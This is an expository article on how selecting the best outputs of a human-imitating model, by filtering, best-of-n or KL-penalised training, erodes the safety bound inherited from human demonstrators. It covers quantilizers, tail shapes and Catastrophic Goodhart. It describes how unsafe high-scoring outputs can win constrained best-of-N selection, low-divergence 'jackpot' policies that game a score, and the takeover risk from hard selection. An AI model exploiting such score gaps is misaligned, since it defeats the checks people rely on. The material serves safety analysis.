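# How rare superhuman results are under human behaviour, and what selecting for them does to safety guarantees

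## What is traded when human-like behaviour is filtered for its best results?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns a task from records of people doing it. The people are the *demonstrators*, and a model that has learned to behave as they would is an *imitator*. The best-known example is a language model after its first stage of training, which has learned only to continue text as human authors would.

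Human-like behaviour is appealing partly because it is safe. Someone who writes essays for a living almost never does anything terrible while writing one, and a faithful copy of that person should be about as harmless. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) formalises this intuition. If an imitator can consult the demonstrator a limited number of times, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge.

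The drawback of pure imitation is that, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues, there is no reason to expect it to produce abilities beyond those of the people it copies. A model that predicts people in general might do a little better, since it can predict somebody more able than anyone in its training data, but it would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do.

An easy way to get better results from an imitator is to let it try many times and keep the best attempt. Developers routinely do this with *best-of-n* sampling, in which a program draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Meta used outputs chosen this way to train its Llama 2 models further. But the chosen outputs are no longer typical of the demonstrators, and the argument for safety depended on outputs being typical.

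### The cost of a filter

The *base distribution* P gives the probability of each output the imitator might produce before filtering. The *score* U is the number used to rank outputs, such as an examiner's mark, a game result, or a second model's rating. U may differ from an output's true value V, since examiners make mistakes. The filter keeps an output only if U reaches some threshold, and the *selection probability* p is the chance that a single draw from P does so. Drawing until an output passes takes 1/p draws on average.

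How far has the filter moved the imitator from where it started? The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the new distribution Q from P. It is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the logarithm of Q(y)/P(y). Roughly, it is the amount of evidence that an observer would expect to gain from one output that Q produced it and P did not. For a filter the calculation takes two lines:

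Q(y) = P(y)/p for every output y that passes, and Q(y) = 0 for every other.

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · log(Q(y)/P(y)) = Σ Q(y) · log(1/p) = log(1/p).

Filtering multiplies the probability of every surviving output by the same factor, 1/p, so the average logarithm of that factor is L = log(1/p), called the *selection cost*. Its unit is the *nat* with natural logarithms and the *bit* with base 2, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. Bits are easier to picture because each one halves the share of outputs that pass. Keeping the top 1% has a selection cost of 6.6 bits (4.6 nats), and keeping one output in a million has a selection cost of 19.9 bits (13.8 nats). Computing time rises much faster than L, since ten more bits require about a thousand times as many draws.

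Here p is the total probability under P of all essays that would score at least as well as a given essay, not the probability of that particular essay. Even a dull thousand-word essay has a tiny probability under P, because any specific essay of that length does.

Best-of-n works a little differently, because it fixes the number of draws and takes whatever threshold results. Suppose the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Replace each output by its rank r, the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. The ranks of ordinary draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n·rⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then the average of log(n·rⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which comes to log n + (n−1)·(−1/n), or

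KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 100 this gives 3.6 nats, one nat less than a strict top-1% filter. It is lower because about 37% of the time none of the hundred draws lands in the top 1%, and the program returns a more ordinary result.

Much of the earlier literature treated this formula as exact for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound when outputs are discrete. The paper's counterexample is a fair coin for which heads scores 1 and tails 0. Best-of-n can at most return heads every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

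The formula is nearly right when repeated outputs are unlikely. If no single output has a probability above δ, the error for n draws is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With a hundred draws and no output likelier than one in a million, the error is below 0.02 nats. Essays easily meet this condition, but answers to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" do not, and Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose for that question at around twenty draws.

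Against a single ordinary draw, the best of n draws wins at most n/(n+1) of the time. If scores do not tie, an output that passes a threshold wins 1 − p/2 of the time, where p is the fraction of draws that pass. To win 99% of these contests, best-of-n must therefore diverge from ordinary behaviour by about 3.6 nats and a threshold by about 3.9. However, the threshold raises the score more for the same amount of computing.

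### What becomes of the guarantee

Let B be the set of outputs that nobody wants, and suppose the demonstrators' record supports a limit on P(B). That limit is the *inherited guarantee*. After the filter, the chance of a bad output is

Q(B) = P(B and passes)/p ≤ P(B)/p.

The inequality holds because the bad outputs that pass the filter are a subset of all bad outputs. For best-of-n, the probability that a bad output is selected is at most n·P(B), because a bad output must be among the n draws to be selected, and the chance that at least one draw is bad is at most n times the chance that a single draw is bad.

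Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that an agent imitating only the top fraction q of human demonstrations takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators did. Jessica Taylor had earlier proposed such agents, called *quantilizers*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, her result means that an agent picking at random from the top 10% of actions has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100.

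Suppose a writer plagiarises one essay in 10,000, and an imitator has learned to do so at exactly the same rate. A program asks the imitator for 100 essays on a subject and submits the one with the highest mark. The chance that the submitted essay is plagiarised is at most 100/10,000, or 1%. The table shows what happens as the number of essays grows. Its last column covers the worst case, in which a plagiarised essay outscores every original one.

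| Drafts | KL divergence (nats) | Limit on plagiarism, n·P(B) | Rate if stolen essays always win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 100% | 63% |

In the last row the bound is *vacuous*: it permits a probability of 1 and so rules nothing out.

How close the true rate comes to the limit depends on how stolen essays score. If the examiner's marks are unrelated to plagiarism, the rate stays at one in 10,000 for any number of drafts. If the examiner spots plagiarism and marks it down, selection makes the program plagiarise less often than the writer. The worst case is plausible, though, because people tend to steal from better writers than themselves.

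*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a worst case for a common setup in which one model discards outputs that look unsafe and a second picks the highest-scoring of the rest. Suppose 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the first model, and score above every safe output. The setup then returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. Lowering that rate to ε only delays the failure until the number of draws is on the order of 1/ε. The result requires that unsafe outputs dominate the very highest scores, and the safety model's average accuracy does not show whether they do.

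The arithmetic is simpler in bits. If the probability of a harmful act is one in 10,000, that amounts to 13.3 bits of protection. Selection that can multiply a probability by 100 uses up half of them, and the remaining 6.6 bits correspond to the 1% in the table. The guarantee no longer gives any protection when p falls to P(B), because the result being selected for is then as rare as the harmful act.

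This subtraction works because a filter that keeps a fraction p of outputs multiplies no output's probability by more than 1/p. A limit on KL divergence alone is much weaker, because the divergence is an average and a policy can concentrate it on a single behaviour. Selecting the top 1% produces a divergence of 4.6 nats and caps the writer's plagiarism rate at 1%. Another policy with the same divergence could plagiarise 57% of the time if all its divergence came from plagiarising more often. This matters in practice because language models mostly get their later training from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) observes. The paper considers the penalty a reasonable safeguard when the base distribution is trustworthy.

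Cohen and colleagues mainly object that the P(B) in the bound is the imitator's probability of B, which may be higher than the person's. Training can make the imitator give reasonable probability to whatever the demonstrator does, but the imitator may also give some probability to things the demonstrator would never do. A cautious predictor should do this in unfamiliar situations, where the training data are not enough to rule those things out. A writer may never have plagiarised, yet her imitator may do so once in 10,000 times, and the bound must use the imitator's rate. They show that a policy can be arbitrarily close to the imitator, and the imitator arbitrarily close to the person in the sense that training secures, while the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

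### Two meanings of "superhuman"

People use "superhuman" both for a result better than a typical person would get and for one better than anyone would get. The two senses require very different amounts of selection, and beating the median takes one bit.

In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) make the weaker meaning precise for automated decisions such as those about loans or parole. They call a classifier "γ-superhuman" if, at least a fraction γ of the time, it does at least as well as a human decision-maker on every measure of accuracy and fairness at once. They point out that if the comparison must be strict, no more than a fraction 1−γ of human decision-makers can meet the standard. For a 99%-superhuman result, that is at most one person in a hundred. The share can be far smaller, because one person's decisions may be more accurate and another's fairer, so that neither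 beats the other on every measure. An imitator that reproduces the human spread therefore needs at least 6.6 bits of selection to produce such a result.

A result is *strongly superhuman* if we would not expect anyone to have achieved it in all the attempts people have made. The more attempts there have been, the more selection it takes to reach such a result. If people have tried something a million times, it takes more than about 20 bits of selection, and for a billion attempts it takes more than about 30.

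The rarity of a move is a poor guide to which side of that line one is on. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. Two games later Lee won with his own Move 78, which had the same odds. A move that rare, at 13 bits, is unlikely on any given turn, but likely to appear somewhere among the enormous number of moves that professionals play. The odds also measure how unusual a move is, not how good it is, and a blunder can be just as unusual.

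The rarity of superhuman results under human-like behaviour is informative only when the score has its own units, such as marks, seconds off a record or problems solved. If "superhuman" simply means "rarer than anything people achieve", such results are rare by definition. With a score in its own units, we can ask how many more bits of selection each further unit requires, which depends on how quickly the distribution of scores thins out towards the top.

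*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post about building quantilizers out of language models, describes the trade-off for a model that imitates a good person. A single sample from the model is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the base distribution. Selecting hard enough to get the chemistry solution weakens the assurance against a takeover. The post adds that this selection is inefficient, because the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of samples while the computation grows in proportion to the number itself. One reader commented that this statistical trade-off is probably a smaller problem than a base distribution that was unsafe to begin with.

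The general claim is that, under human-like behaviour, the probability p of a result falls exponentially as the result improves, so p is minuscule for strongly superhuman results. The demonstrators' probability P(B) of a disastrous act is small, but larger than that. P(B)/p therefore passes 1 before the results become strongly superhuman, and the guarantee inherited from the demonstrators no longer limits the chance of disaster.

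The first step is a claim about the shape of a distribution, which someone would have to measure. The second compares two rare events, and either could be the rarer one. If the wanted result occurs once in a billion attempts and the disaster once in a trillion, the bound limits the chance of disaster after filtering to 0.1%. If the two figures are swapped, the bound rules out nothing, although the disaster may still be unlikely, as the example of the examiner who ignores plagiarism shows.

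## How much better does the result get as selection becomes stricter?

The strength of selection is L = ln(1/p), where p is the fraction of outputs kept. A filter that keeps the best thousandth of an imitator's outputs has an L of 6.9 nats. Tightening it to the best millionth doubles L to 13.8 nats, whatever the outputs are. The lowest score that passes may barely change or may rise thirtyfold, depending on how quickly higher scores become rarer.

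To compare different kinds of score, we can measure each output's rarity as ln(1/p), where p is the chance that an ordinary draw would pass a filter with its threshold at that output's score. An essay better than 99% of the others has a rarity of 4.6 nats. If scores are continuous, the chance that an ordinary draw has a rarity above L is e^(−L), so rarity follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 nat, whether the scores are marks, profits or running times. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses this fact to prove the formula for the divergence of best-of-n without assuming, as Beirami and colleagues did, that the model has finitely many outputs. The best of n draws has an average rarity of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or roughly ln n + 0.58.

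What differs from one kind of score to another is the function that converts a cost into a score.

### From cost to score

The threshold is simplest to calculate when scores are exponentially distributed. If the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t/s), then a filter that passes a share e^(−L) of results has threshold t = sL. Each halving of that share raises the threshold by 0.69s, however strict the filter already is.

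For normal scores, the chance of landing more than t standard deviations above the average is close to e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Setting this equal to p and ignoring the denominator puts the threshold about σ√(2L) above the average, where L = ln(1/p). This overshoots by 20% at p = 10⁻³ and by 6% at p = 10⁻¹². *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives the standard correction, which subtracts (ln L + ln 4π)/(2√(2L)) standard deviations. At p = 10⁻⁶ this gives 4.77σ, compared with a true value of 4.75σ.

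A lognormal score is one whose logarithm is normal, as happens when a result is the product of many independent factors. Its threshold is the exponential of the normal threshold, or about exp(σ√(2L)) for a score with a median of 1. Taking the exponential magnifies the small error in the normal approximation. With σ = 1, the formula gives a threshold of 192 at one in a million, but the true threshold is 116.

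A Pareto score has a power-law tail. It exceeds t with probability t^(−α) for every t above 1, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Setting this probability to 1/n gives the threshold t = n^(1/α), which equals e^(L/α) with L = ln n.

If scores have a maximum, the threshold approaches it as selection becomes stricter. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold for the top e^(−L) of results is 1 − e^(−L), and each extra bit of selection halves the remaining gap to the maximum. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a more flexible model, in which the chance of scoring within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), so the gap is e^(−κL). If κ is 0.1, very high scores are rare, and the threshold rises from 0.50 at one in a thousand to 0.94 at one in a trillion.

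The table gives exact thresholds for one example of each kind. The normal score has average 0 and standard deviation 1, the exponential score has average 1, the lognormal score has a median of 1 and σ = 1, and the Pareto score has α = 2 and a minimum of 1.

| Score | Growth with L | p = 10⁻³ | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻⁹ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection cost in nats | L | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 27.6 |
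| Selection cost in bits | 1.44 L | 10.0 | 19.9 | 29.9 | 39.9 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1 − e^(−L) | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 10⁻¹² |
| Normal | about √(2L) | 3.1 | 4.75 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Exponential | L | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 | 27.6 |
| Lognormal | about e^√(2L) | 22 | 116 | 403 | 1,135 |
| Pareto | e^(L/2) | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000,000 |

The units differ from row to row, so values are comparable only within a row. Tightening selection from one in a thousand to one in a trillion quadruples the KL divergence between the selected and unselected distributions. The threshold rises by a factor of 2.3 for the normal distribution, 4 for the exponential, 52 for the lognormal and about 32,000 for the Pareto.

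The kind of tail determines only what happens once selection is strict enough. A lognormal score with σ = 2 has thresholds of about 480, 13,000, 160,000 and 1.3 million in the same four columns. All four are higher than the Pareto thresholds, although the Pareto score has the heavier tail and must eventually overtake the lognormal. Within the amount of sampling a program could perform, a distribution's parameters can matter as much as its family.

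### Doubling a normal gain

The normal threshold grows with the square root of L, the logarithm of the number of draws. Doubling the best draw's gain over the average therefore requires L to be four times as large, which means taking about n⁴ draws instead of n.

The fourth power is the limit for large n, and the power is somewhat lower for the sizes in the table. Doubling the one-in-a-thousand threshold of 3.09σ requires selecting about one output in three billion, which is a thousand raised to the power 3.2. Doubling the one-in-a-million threshold requires one in 10²¹, a power of 3.5. In best-of-n selection, each tenfold increase in the number of draws also adds less to the average result than the one before. The best of 10 normal draws averages 1.54σ, the best of 100 averages 2.51σ, the best of 1,000 averages 3.24σ and the best of 10,000 averages 3.85σ.

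Under a normal distribution, a result 10 standard deviations (10σ) above the average has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so reaching it takes 77 bits of selection. A 20σ result takes 294 bits, and finding one by sampling would need about 4 × 10⁸⁸ draws on average, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Under an exponential distribution, a 10σ result takes only 16 bits and a 20σ result takes 30. How superhuman a 10σ result is therefore depends on the type of distribution.

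Each step also takes more bits than the one before. Moving a normal threshold from 5σ to 6σ takes 8 additional bits, and moving it from 10σ to 11σ takes 15. If marks were normal, selection that used up all 13.3 bits of protection in the plagiarism example would reach 3.7σ. With the Pareto scores in the table, it would reach 100 times the minimum.

### How predictable the best result is

Thresholds describe a filter, but for best-of-n it also matters how much the best result varies from one batch of n draws to the next. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, describes this variation. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) restates its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, for use on language models. Under the theorem, if the distribution of the maximum of n independent draws settles into a stable shape as n grows, after shifting and rescaling, that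 shape is a Weibull, Gumbel or Fréchet distribution. Bounded scores such as uniform ones lead to the Weibull; normal and exponential scores lead to the Gumbel; and Pareto scores lead to the Fréchet.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) expresses the same classification as a single shape parameter, ξ, which is negative for bounded tails, zero for exponential ones and positive for power-law ones such as the Pareto, where ξ = 1/α. But a measured ξ near zero does not prove that a tail is light. A lognormal score has ξ = 0 because its maximum follows the Gumbel shape, yet it is heavy-tailed, since its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

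Yano and colleagues' formulas show that the maximum of n normal scores becomes more predictable as n grows. The scale of its variation is 0.32σ for a thousand draws and 0.21σ for a million. In four out of five batches of a million draws, the maximum is between 4.6σ and 5.2σ. For exponential scores, the variation stays constant as n grows. For Pareto scores, it grows as fast as the maximum. With α = 2, four out of five batches of a million draws have a maximum between about 660 and 3,100.

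### A ceiling that no method can pass

So far selection has meant filtering or best-of-n. Developers also use reinforcement learning and other training methods that change the probabilities of outputs in more complicated ways. If the scores are light-tailed enough, the gain from any method is limited for a given divergence.

The proof rests on an identity. Take any function h of the outputs, and define a new distribution P_h(y) = P(y)·e^(h(y))/Z, where Z is the average of e^h under P. Then ln(Q/P) = ln(Q/P_h) + h − ln Z for every output. Averaging both sides under Q gives

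KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_h) + E_Q[h] − ln E_P[e^h].

A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[h] − ln E_P[e^h]. This is one half of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, in which KL(Q‖P) equals the largest value of the right-hand side over all h.

Now let μ be the average score under P and choose h = λ(U − μ) for some positive number λ. Write K for KL(Q‖P). The inequality becomes

λ·(E_Q[U] − μ) ≤ K + ln E_P[e^(λ(U−μ))].

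A score is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if the last term is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Normal scores meet this condition exactly, with σ equal to their standard deviation. Dividing by λ, we get

gain ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every positive λ, so we may pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is λ = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The argument doesn't depend on how Q was produced, so it covers filtering, best-of-n and reinforcement learning alike. Mroueh concludes that for sub-Gaussian scores, only a base distribution with fatter tails can exceed this ceiling, and a better algorithm cannot. For sub-gamma scores, a class that includes the exponential, Mroueh's ceiling is σ√(2K) + cK, where c measures how slowly the tail decays. The second term dominates at large divergences, so the ceiling grows in proportion to K.

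Simple methods come close to the ceiling. On normal scores, a top-1% filter has a divergence of 4.6 nats and an average gain of 2.67σ, compared with a ceiling of 3.03σ. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 nats and an average gain of 2.51σ, compared with a ceiling of 2.69σ.

Bounded scores are always sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the distance R between the lowest and highest possible scores. The ceiling on the gain is then R√(K/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound in a different way for best-of-n and related methods. When K is above 2 nats, the ceiling is uninformative because it exceeds R, and no gain can be larger than R. For the fair coin in Beirami and colleagues' counterexample, the ceiling at the largest possible divergence is 0.59, and the actual gain is 0.5.

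### Which selection rule is best

The identity that gives the ceiling also shows how to reach it. *Exponential tilting* multiplies each output's probability under P by e^(λU) and rescales. Suppose we choose λ so that the resulting distribution, P_h, has a divergence of exactly K from P. For any Q with a divergence of at most K, the identity gives λ·E_Q[U] ≤ K + ln E_P[e^(λU)], with equality for P_h, so no distribution within the budget has a higher average score. For normal scores, tilting shifts the whole bell curve upwards without changing its width and raises the average score by exactly σ√(2K).

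Best-of-n can fall well short of tilting when there are few possible outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, whose probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose scores are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-5 raises the average score from 0.09 to 0.28 at a divergence of 0.60 nats, while tilting with the same divergence raises it to 0.37. The middle output is often the best of five, so best-of-5 returns it 54% of the time and the top output only 23% of the time. Tilting returns the middle output 18% of the time and the top one 41%. The paper proposes drawing n outputs and choosing among them at random with weights proportional to e^(λU), and proves that the result approaches the tilted distribution at a rate of 1/n.

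Tilting is optimal when the KL divergence is limited. The inherited guarantee instead depends on a cap, C, on how many times more likely selection can make any output. Under that cap, the best rule is to keep the top 1/C of the base distribution, as a quantilizer does.

Keeping only the top 1/C of ordinary outputs gives the highest average score of any selection rule that multiplies no output's probability by more than C. This filter multiplies the probability of every output above its threshold by C and discards every output below it. Any other rule within the cap must move some probability from outputs above the threshold to outputs below it, which lowers the average. Best-of-n has a cap of n, since it multiplies an output's probability by n·rⁿ⁻¹, where r is the fraction of ordinary outputs that score lower, but it leaves some probability below the threshold. This is why best-of-100 averages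 2.51σ on normal scores and the top-1% filter averages 2.67σ.

The choice between the two rules affects safety. In the worst case of the plagiarism example, where stolen essays outscore every original one, a top-1% filter gives an average mark of 2.67σ and submits a stolen essay 1% of the time. Tilting with the same divergence of 4.6 nats raises the average to 3.03σ but submits a stolen essay 25% of the time, because it puts no limit on how much it favours the very highest scores.

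### Jackpots under heavy tails

The proof of the ceiling requires the average of e^(λU) under the base distribution to be finite for some positive λ. For heavy-tailed scores, this average is infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality gives no limit and the tilted distribution does not exist.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the failure is not an artefact of the method of proof. Their Theorem 1 shows that for any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite average, any target M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has an average above M and a divergence from the base below ε.

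The construction is simple. Shift the scores so that their average is zero, and pick a desired gain c. Then choose a high threshold t, and write p_t for the chance that an ordinary output exceeds it. Raise the total probability of the outputs above t from p_t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scale the other outputs down evenly to make room. The outputs above t score more than t, so they add at least (c/t)·t = c to the average, while the rest still average about zero. The divergence comes to no more than about

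(c/t)·ln(1/p_t) = c·L(t)/t,

where L(t) is the selection cost of the threshold t. Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail as one for which e^(at)·p_t grows without limit for every positive a, however small. Taking logarithms, at − L(t) grows without limit for every such a, which is possible only if L(t)/t shrinks to zero. As t rises, the gain stays near c or above it and the divergence vanishes.

The Pareto score with α = 2 has an average of 2, and outputs above a threshold t average 2t. The table shows three distributions that each raise the average score to 22.

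| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t before | Chance after | KL divergence (nats) | Factor on outputs above t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 10⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10⁵ | 0.00015 | 10⁷ |
| 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10⁸ | 0.0000002 | 10¹⁰ |

An average eleven times the ordinary one corresponds to a divergence too small to detect in practice, because nearly all the gain comes from very high scores that almost never occur. The last column gives the largest factor by which any output's probability is multiplied, and by that measure the third distribution is the most extreme of the three. Capping this factor rules out such constructions, because a cap of C limits the average of any non-negative score to C times its ordinary value. For the Pareto score, a cap of 100 allows an average of at most 20, reached by keeping the top 1%.

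Kwa and colleagues plot the same effect for Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. If the chance of exceeding a threshold t is increased to t^(−0.8), the average grows without limit as t increases, while the divergence goes to zero. They also extend the theorem to language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by showing that some token-by-token policy produces the altered distribution over whole texts.

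Their Theorem 2 covers light-tailed scores. If the divergence is bounded, so is the average score, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. This also follows from the inequality above. A light tail makes the average of e^(λU) finite for some positive λ, which bounds the gain at any fixed K. When K is small, setting λ to √K makes the first term on the right, K/λ, equal to √K, and the second term also shrinks to zero with λ.

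Theorem 1 states that such distributions exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that when a developer maximises score minus a penalty on divergence, score and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit than divergence is to vanish. Their Theorems 5 and 6 address whether a jackpot has any true value when scores contain errors.

### A high average and a reliably good result

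A program with a jackpot policy returns an ordinary result nearly every time. Suppose instead that somebody wants a good result on demand. If an ordinary output passes a threshold with probability p, any method that passes it with probability q has a divergence of at least

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)),

because the divergence between two distributions cannot be smaller than the divergence between the two pass rates that they produce. When p is tiny this is about qL, minus a correction that never exceeds 0.69 nats.

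Passing a one-in-a-million threshold 1% of the time takes 0.08 nats, passing it half the time takes 6.2 nats, and passing it 90% of the time takes 12.1 nats. These figures are the same for every kind of score. If the scores have a heavy tail, the one-in-a-million result is much further above the ordinary one, but producing it reliably takes just as many nats.

Making repeated attempts doesn't avoid the divergence either. A program that passes 1% of the time takes a hundred attempts on average to produce one success, and the divergences over a hundred independent attempts add up to 8.2 nats.

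Whether a high average is enough depends on the use. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, for which total profit is a reasonable goal and returns are heavy-tailed. An investor who can make many bets may be satisfied with rare, large gains. But someone who needs a proof of one particular theorem needs the method to succeed on that theorem, and a high average score over a thousand theorems doesn't ensure that.

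The same arithmetic applies to the inherited safety guarantee. If a policy returns ordinary outputs 99% of the time, its chance of a bad output can rise by at most about one percentage point, even if every high-scoring output is bad. The guarantee mostly holds because the policy has changed little. This limit doesn't apply when selection is strong enough to return a high-scoring output every time.

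### When "exponentially rare" is true

The claim that better results are exponentially rare means that p falls at least as fast as e^(−ax) as the score x rises, for some positive a. Equivalently, L(x) grows at least in proportion to x. This is the definition of a light tail, so the claim holds for light-tailed scores but not for heavy-tailed ones, for which L(x)/x goes to zero. For normal scores, which are light-tailed, the claim understates how rare better results are, because L grows with the square of x. For a Pareto score, which is heavy-tailed, L = α·ln x, so each doubling of the score adds α bits to L, however high the score already is.

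Suppose people have attempted a task a million times, and their best result lies at the one-in-a-million threshold. With the score distributions in the first table, doubling that record requires 2 more bits if scores are Pareto, 5 more if they are lognormal, 20 more if they are exponential and 50 more if they are normal, with normal scores measured from their average. An imitator that reproduced the human distribution would therefore beat the record by a factor of two about once in four million draws if scores are Pareto, and about once in 10²¹ if they are normal.

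The answer also depends on the units. The logarithm of a Pareto score is exponentially distributed, and the logarithm of a lognormal score is normally distributed, so the same set of programs could have heavy-tailed running speeds and light-tailed logarithms of speed. Taking logarithms doesn't change any program's rank or how strict selection must be to reach it. It does change whether "twice as good" means twice the speed or twice the logarithm of the speed, so the word "exponentially" has no clear meaning until someone decides which of these counts as the improvement.

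"Heavy-tailed" can also mean different things in different papers. Hsu and colleagues use it for bounded scores when many outputs score close to the maximum, so the gains from stricter selection run out soonest for these scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a limit on the length of its text has only finitely many outputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They treat a score as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

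## How are the results of people and of language models spread in fact?

Personnel psychologists assumed for decades that job performance follows a normal distribution. If a manager put most of the staff in the lowest category, researchers blamed the manager's severity and corrected the ratings. If one employee made a disproportionate share of a firm's sales, the usual advice was to drop that person from the data or lower the figure. Data adjusted in this way cannot be used to test whether performance is normally distributed.

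### The dispute over job performance

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) compares how well a normal curve and a Pareto curve fit 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. It uses measures such as papers published, award nominations, terms in office and goals, and leaves out supervisors' ratings. It measures fit with a chi-square statistic, which grows with the gap between a curve and the observed counts. The Pareto curve fit better in 186 of the 198 samples, including all 54 scientific fields and all 42 groups of entertainers, but only 31 of the 42 groups of politicians.

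Three of their samples show roughly how inaccurate the normal curve is. The last two columns convert the counts into how much selection is needed to reach that level.

| Group | People | Level | Number expected if normal | Number observed | Cost if normal | Cost observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more papers | 35 | 460 | 9.5 bits | 5.8 bits |
| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | more than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 | 9.4 bits | 5.7 bits |
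| US Representatives | 8,976 | more than 13 terms | 13 | 173 | 9.4 bits | 5.7 bits |

In each group, about thirteen times as many people reached the level as the normal curve predicts, so selecting for it takes nearly four fewer bits.

But the normal curve's poor fit doesn't show that the Pareto curve is right, because many curves that start at one paper and slope downwards would fit better than the normal curve. The agricultural researchers published 1.9 papers on average with a standard deviation of 2.5, and a normal distribution with those figures would give 23% of them a negative number of papers.

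Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argue that a measure can show how job performance is distributed only if it meets seven conditions. It must reflect behaviour, combine several behaviours, cover the full range of performers and the full range of performance, refer to a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and be free of distortion by people's motives. In their data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and computer simulations, measures that broke one or more of these conditions gave highly skewed distributions. A normal curve fitted better when the measures came closer to meeting the conditions. They conclude that large departures from normality are in many cases an artefact of measurement.

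Several of the 2012 samples break these conditions. The Grammy sample leaves out every musician who never received a nomination, and it mixes long careers with short ones. O'Boyle and Aguinis had tried to rule out the effect of career length by looking at single teams in a single season, where the Pareto curve fit better in 84 of 94 comparisons. But each team had only 9 to 30 players, which is very few for judging the shape of a tail.

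The condition about combining behaviours is reasonable for comparing employees but less so for judging what selection from an imitator can achieve, because a best-of-n program picks a single piece of work. Adding up many pieces makes the total closer to normally distributed, even if the single pieces have a skewed distribution. Yearly totals can therefore be normally distributed even when the distribution of single essays or proofs is much more uneven.

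### Skewed does not mean heavy-tailed

Five years after the first paper, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared a wider choice of distributions, seven in all, on 229 samples in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*. The samples again covered researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and also included bank tellers, call-centre staff and factory workers. For each pair of distributions, they computed how much more probable the data were under one than under the other, and they discarded any distribution that fit worse than another by more than chance would explain.

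The pure power law had looked strong against the normal curve, but it was the likely best description of only 2% of the samples, compared with 6% for the lognormal and 5% for the normal. A power law with an exponential cutoff, in which the density of a power law is multiplied by e^(−λt), was the likely best description of 49%, and a plain exponential of another 25%. Four of the eight samples of bank tellers were classified as normal.

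A power law with a cutoff resembles a Pareto distribution at moderate scores and an exponential one at higher scores. Like the exponential, it is light-tailed, so on this reading about three quarters of the samples support the claim that better results are exponentially rare.

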